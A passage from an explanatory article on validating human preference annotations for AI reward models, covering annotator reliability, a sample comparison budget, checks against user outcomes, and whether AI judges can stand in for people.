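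If a dataset has no repeated comparisons, a developer may still be able to estimate its reliability. Clayton and colleagues compared the choices that each person made in different tasks of the same survey. The fewer attributes two tasks differed in, the more often the person picked the same side. The researchers fitted a line to this pattern and extended it to tasks with no differences, which gave estimates close to those from actual repeats in all eight experiments. AI responses don't come with a list of attributes, so a developer would need another way to measure how similar two pairs are. Comparing their wording isn't enough, because two pairs can be worded almost identically and still differ in the one fact that matters.

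Small changes in wording can affect annotators' judgments. When Ghafouri and colleagues changed only the surface wording of some prompts in a small survey, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to content with the same meaning. An annotation project can check whether its instructions have a similar effect by giving a random group of annotators a reworded version.

Repeating comparisons and swapping the order of the replies won't detect annotators who consistently interpret "helpful" differently from each other. If half of them always choose the blunt reply because it is more informative, and the other half always choose the gentle one because it is more supportive, each annotator's reliability is 100% but the vote is split 50/50. The developer might conclude that the annotators have opposite tastes and train two models, when they had actually interpreted the question differently.

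A more specific question can separate these explanations. The developer could ask a random half of the annotators which reply would do more to improve the letter. If 85% of them choose the blunt reply, most of the disagreement came from different readings of "helpful". If they still split evenly, they probably disagree about what improves a letter. Survey researchers use a related method, differential item functioning analysis, to find people who agree on specific questions, such as which reply is more informative, but answer the general one differently.

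### A budget of 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 comparisons of replies about cover letters. The breakdown below shows one way to divide them. The figures assume independent answers, so they are somewhat optimistic if each annotator judges many pairs.

| Use | Comparisons | What the developer can detect or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 5,900 | Mainly for training |
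| Repeats of ordinary pairs by the same person | 500 | Reliability, to within 4 points |
| Ordinary pairs with reworded instructions | 500 | A 9-point change in how often longer replies win |
| Ordinary pairs with a tie option | 500 | The share of ties, to within about 4 points |
| Pairs with randomized features | 1,600 | A feature that wins 55% of the time instead of 50% |
| Users with a letter of their own | 1,000 | A 13-point effect of having something at stake |

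Randomizing the sides costs nothing. Across 10,000 comparisons, the left-hand reply should win 50% of the time, give or take one point.

If people repeat their choice in 385 of the 500 repeats, reliability is 0.77, with a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.81. The formulas from the section on repeated choices give a swapping error of 0.133, and the developer corrects an attribute's effect by multiplying it by 1.36. The interval for reliability implies a range of 1.28 to 1.46 for this factor.

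Suppose longer replies win 56% of the about 800 randomized pairs that differ in length, 6 points above an even split. The corrected effect is 8.2 points. Uncertainty about the correction factor alone gives a range of 7.7 to 8.8 points, but the limited number of pairs gives a margin of error of almost 5 points either way. So the developer would gain little by paying for more repeats. Even 1,000 would only narrow the factor's range to between 1.30 and 1.43.

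Comparisons between groups need more repeats because reliability varies by group. With 100 repeats from each of five age groups, the correction factor for a group with a reliability of 0.77 could be from 1.19 to 1.63.

The correction also can't restore the precision lost to slips. If 55% of people prefer warm replies, slips will reduce the share of recorded choices for those replies to about 53.7%. Detecting the preference then takes about 2,900 randomized pairs, compared with 1,600 without slips. A developer with this budget should therefore expect to miss some small preferences.

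In a validation study, 1,000 users would each see the opening lines of two replies about their own letter and pick one. A random half would receive the rest of the reply they picked. The others would know in advance that a coin flip decides which reply they get. Any difference between the two groups' choices would come from whether the choice determined the reply they received, though with 1,000 users the study could detect only large differences.

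Because the coin flip decides which reply each of these 500 people works with, the developer can also fairly compare the letters of those who got a warm reply with the letters of those who got a neutral one. After sending their letters, the participants could read both replies in full and say which they would rather have had. Some will favor the reply they used, but the coin flip spreads that bias evenly between the two.

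### Comparing predictions with results

The last step is to check whether the annotators' preferences predict what these users say afterwards. In the invented results below, each feature's effect is how many percentage points its win rate is above or below 50%, counting only pairs that differ in that feature.

| Feature of the reply | Annotators, recorded | Annotators, corrected | Users afterwards | Error |
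|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about what employers expect | +22 | +30 | +27 | 3 |
| 350 words instead of 150 | +6 | +8 | −4 | 12 |
| Warm instead of neutral | −3 | −4 | +5 | 9 |
| List instead of paragraphs | +4 | +5 | +4 | 1 |

The developer should report the mean error of about 6 points, the largest error of 12 points and the correlation of 0.81. The Swiss citizenship study used the same measures to compare its survey formats with real votes.

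The correlation alone would be misleading, because it is high only when correctness is included. Both groups care a great deal about correctness, which outweighs the other rows in the calculation. Without the correctness row, the correlation is −0.76. A reward model trained on these annotations would make replies longer and cooler, although users preferred shorter, warmer ones. The developer can start by investigating the largest error.

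With samples of this size, chance would produce a mean error of about 3 points even if annotators and users had identical preferences, so the report should give that figure too. Users also make mistakes in their answers, which shrink the measured effects but don't reverse them.

If the outcome is something else, such as an expert's grade for the finished letter, the developer can't subtract one column from the other because the units differ. She can still check whether the features that annotators like also lead to better letters.

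### Could AI judges replace the people?

AI judgments cost much less than human ones, so researchers may want to run the whole protocol on AI models. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) tested this replacement on six published conjoint studies. It gave five AI models each participant's demographic details and the same pairs of options, then compared the models' answers with the participants' answers.

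In all 13 experiments across the six studies, all five AI models were good at reproducing how often people chose options with each attribute. They usually got the direction of an attribute's effect right too, but often got its size wrong. The typical error frequently exceeded 5 percentage points, which is as large as the median effect in well-known conjoint experiments. Results for subgroups were even less accurate. Switching models often changed an estimated effect by more than sampling error would.

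None of the models reached the study's threshold of 0.7 for matching individual choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect. People's inconsistency explains only part of this, since it would still have allowed a match of about 87%.

Clayton and colleagues repeated eight studies, including all six of these, with new human participants. The median correlation between the new and original estimates was 0.9. The AI models came close to that in some studies, but in others their estimates had no clear correlation with people's. The models may also have had an unfair advantage, since the original results were published and could have been in their training data.

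Hung and colleagues chose cheaper models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and avoided those that reason at length. Much stronger models are available now and might do better, but a developer would still need human answers to check.

AI judges can make a small human sample go further. Suppose an AI model judges all 10,000 pairs and people judge 1,000 of them. If the AI picks the longer reply 12 points more often than people do on the shared pairs, the developer can subtract 12 points from its result on the full set. How much this helps depends on the share g of individual choices on which the AI and people agree. If the choices are evenly split, the human sample is worth at most this many times its actual size:

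1 / (1 − (2g − 1)²)

If they agree 70% of the time, the 1,000 human answers are worth about 1,190. If they agree 87% of the time, the highest rate possible in this example given human error, those answers are worth about 2,170.

Some of the checks need human annotators. An AI model giving the same answer twice is not evidence that annotators would. A model also has nothing at stake, such as a letter to send or an interview that could go badly, so it can't show how stakes change a person's choice. It could help prepare the checks, for example by trying out instructions or confirming that a reply meant to be warm is warm.

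### Which checks are worth paying for?

Randomizing the side each response appears on costs nothing, and neither does recording which annotator made each choice. The 500 repeats would cost between $500 and $5,000 at prices of $1 to $10 per comparison. Spending that money on 500 more training pairs would reduce sampling error by only about 2.5%, which for nearly any project is worth less than knowing how reliable the data is.

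Deciding whether to run the full protocol is harder. It leaves about 7,500 of the 10,000 comparisons for ordinary training, counting the randomized pairs, which increases sampling error by about 15%. Involving users is likely to be the most expensive part, because the developer has to find people with real letters and contact them again later. That expense would be hard to justify for poems, but for advice on health or careers, where annotators are most likely to misjudge what users need, involving users is probably the most valuable part.

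Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that checking everything would be expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative. They don't know how much checking is enough to improve the data noticeably.

There is much less evidence that these checks lead to better trained systems.

| Change to the data or training | Evidence of a better trained system |
|---|---|
| Filtering or weighting annotators by consistency | Untested, according to Ghafouri and colleagues |
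| Keeping ties and modeling them | Avoided a decline in translations and summaries, but automatic metrics had defined the ties |
| Asking for feedback after the outcome | Better purchases in a study with 200 people, but the training used simulated customers and outcomes |
| Training on reasons as well as choices | Higher average benchmark scores in Lai and colleagues |

The evidence for delayed feedback is the most relevant to users, because real people tried the trained chatbots.

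Reasons are cheaper to collect, and some projects already ask annotators for them. Lai and colleagues rewarded some reward models for any correct verdict and others only when the reason was also sound. Language models trained with the second kind scored an average of 2.1 or 2.3 points higher across eight benchmarks, depending on the size of the reward model. The gains were uneven, and with the smaller reward model, the score on one instruction-following test fell from 30.3 to 26.9. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons, so the study is weaker evidence for paying people to explain their choices.

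Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts sometimes made its reasons worse. The larger reward model's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

Validation can also be worth its cost without improving any model if it stops a developer from using a bad dataset. To test whether it can improve models as well, two teams could each spend the same budget. One would buy 10,000 ordinary comparisons and train on all of them. The other would run the protocol, fix any problems that turned up, and train on the remaining comparisons. People with letters to send would then each work with a reply from one of the two systems, chosen at random, and experts would grade the results without knowing which system had helped.
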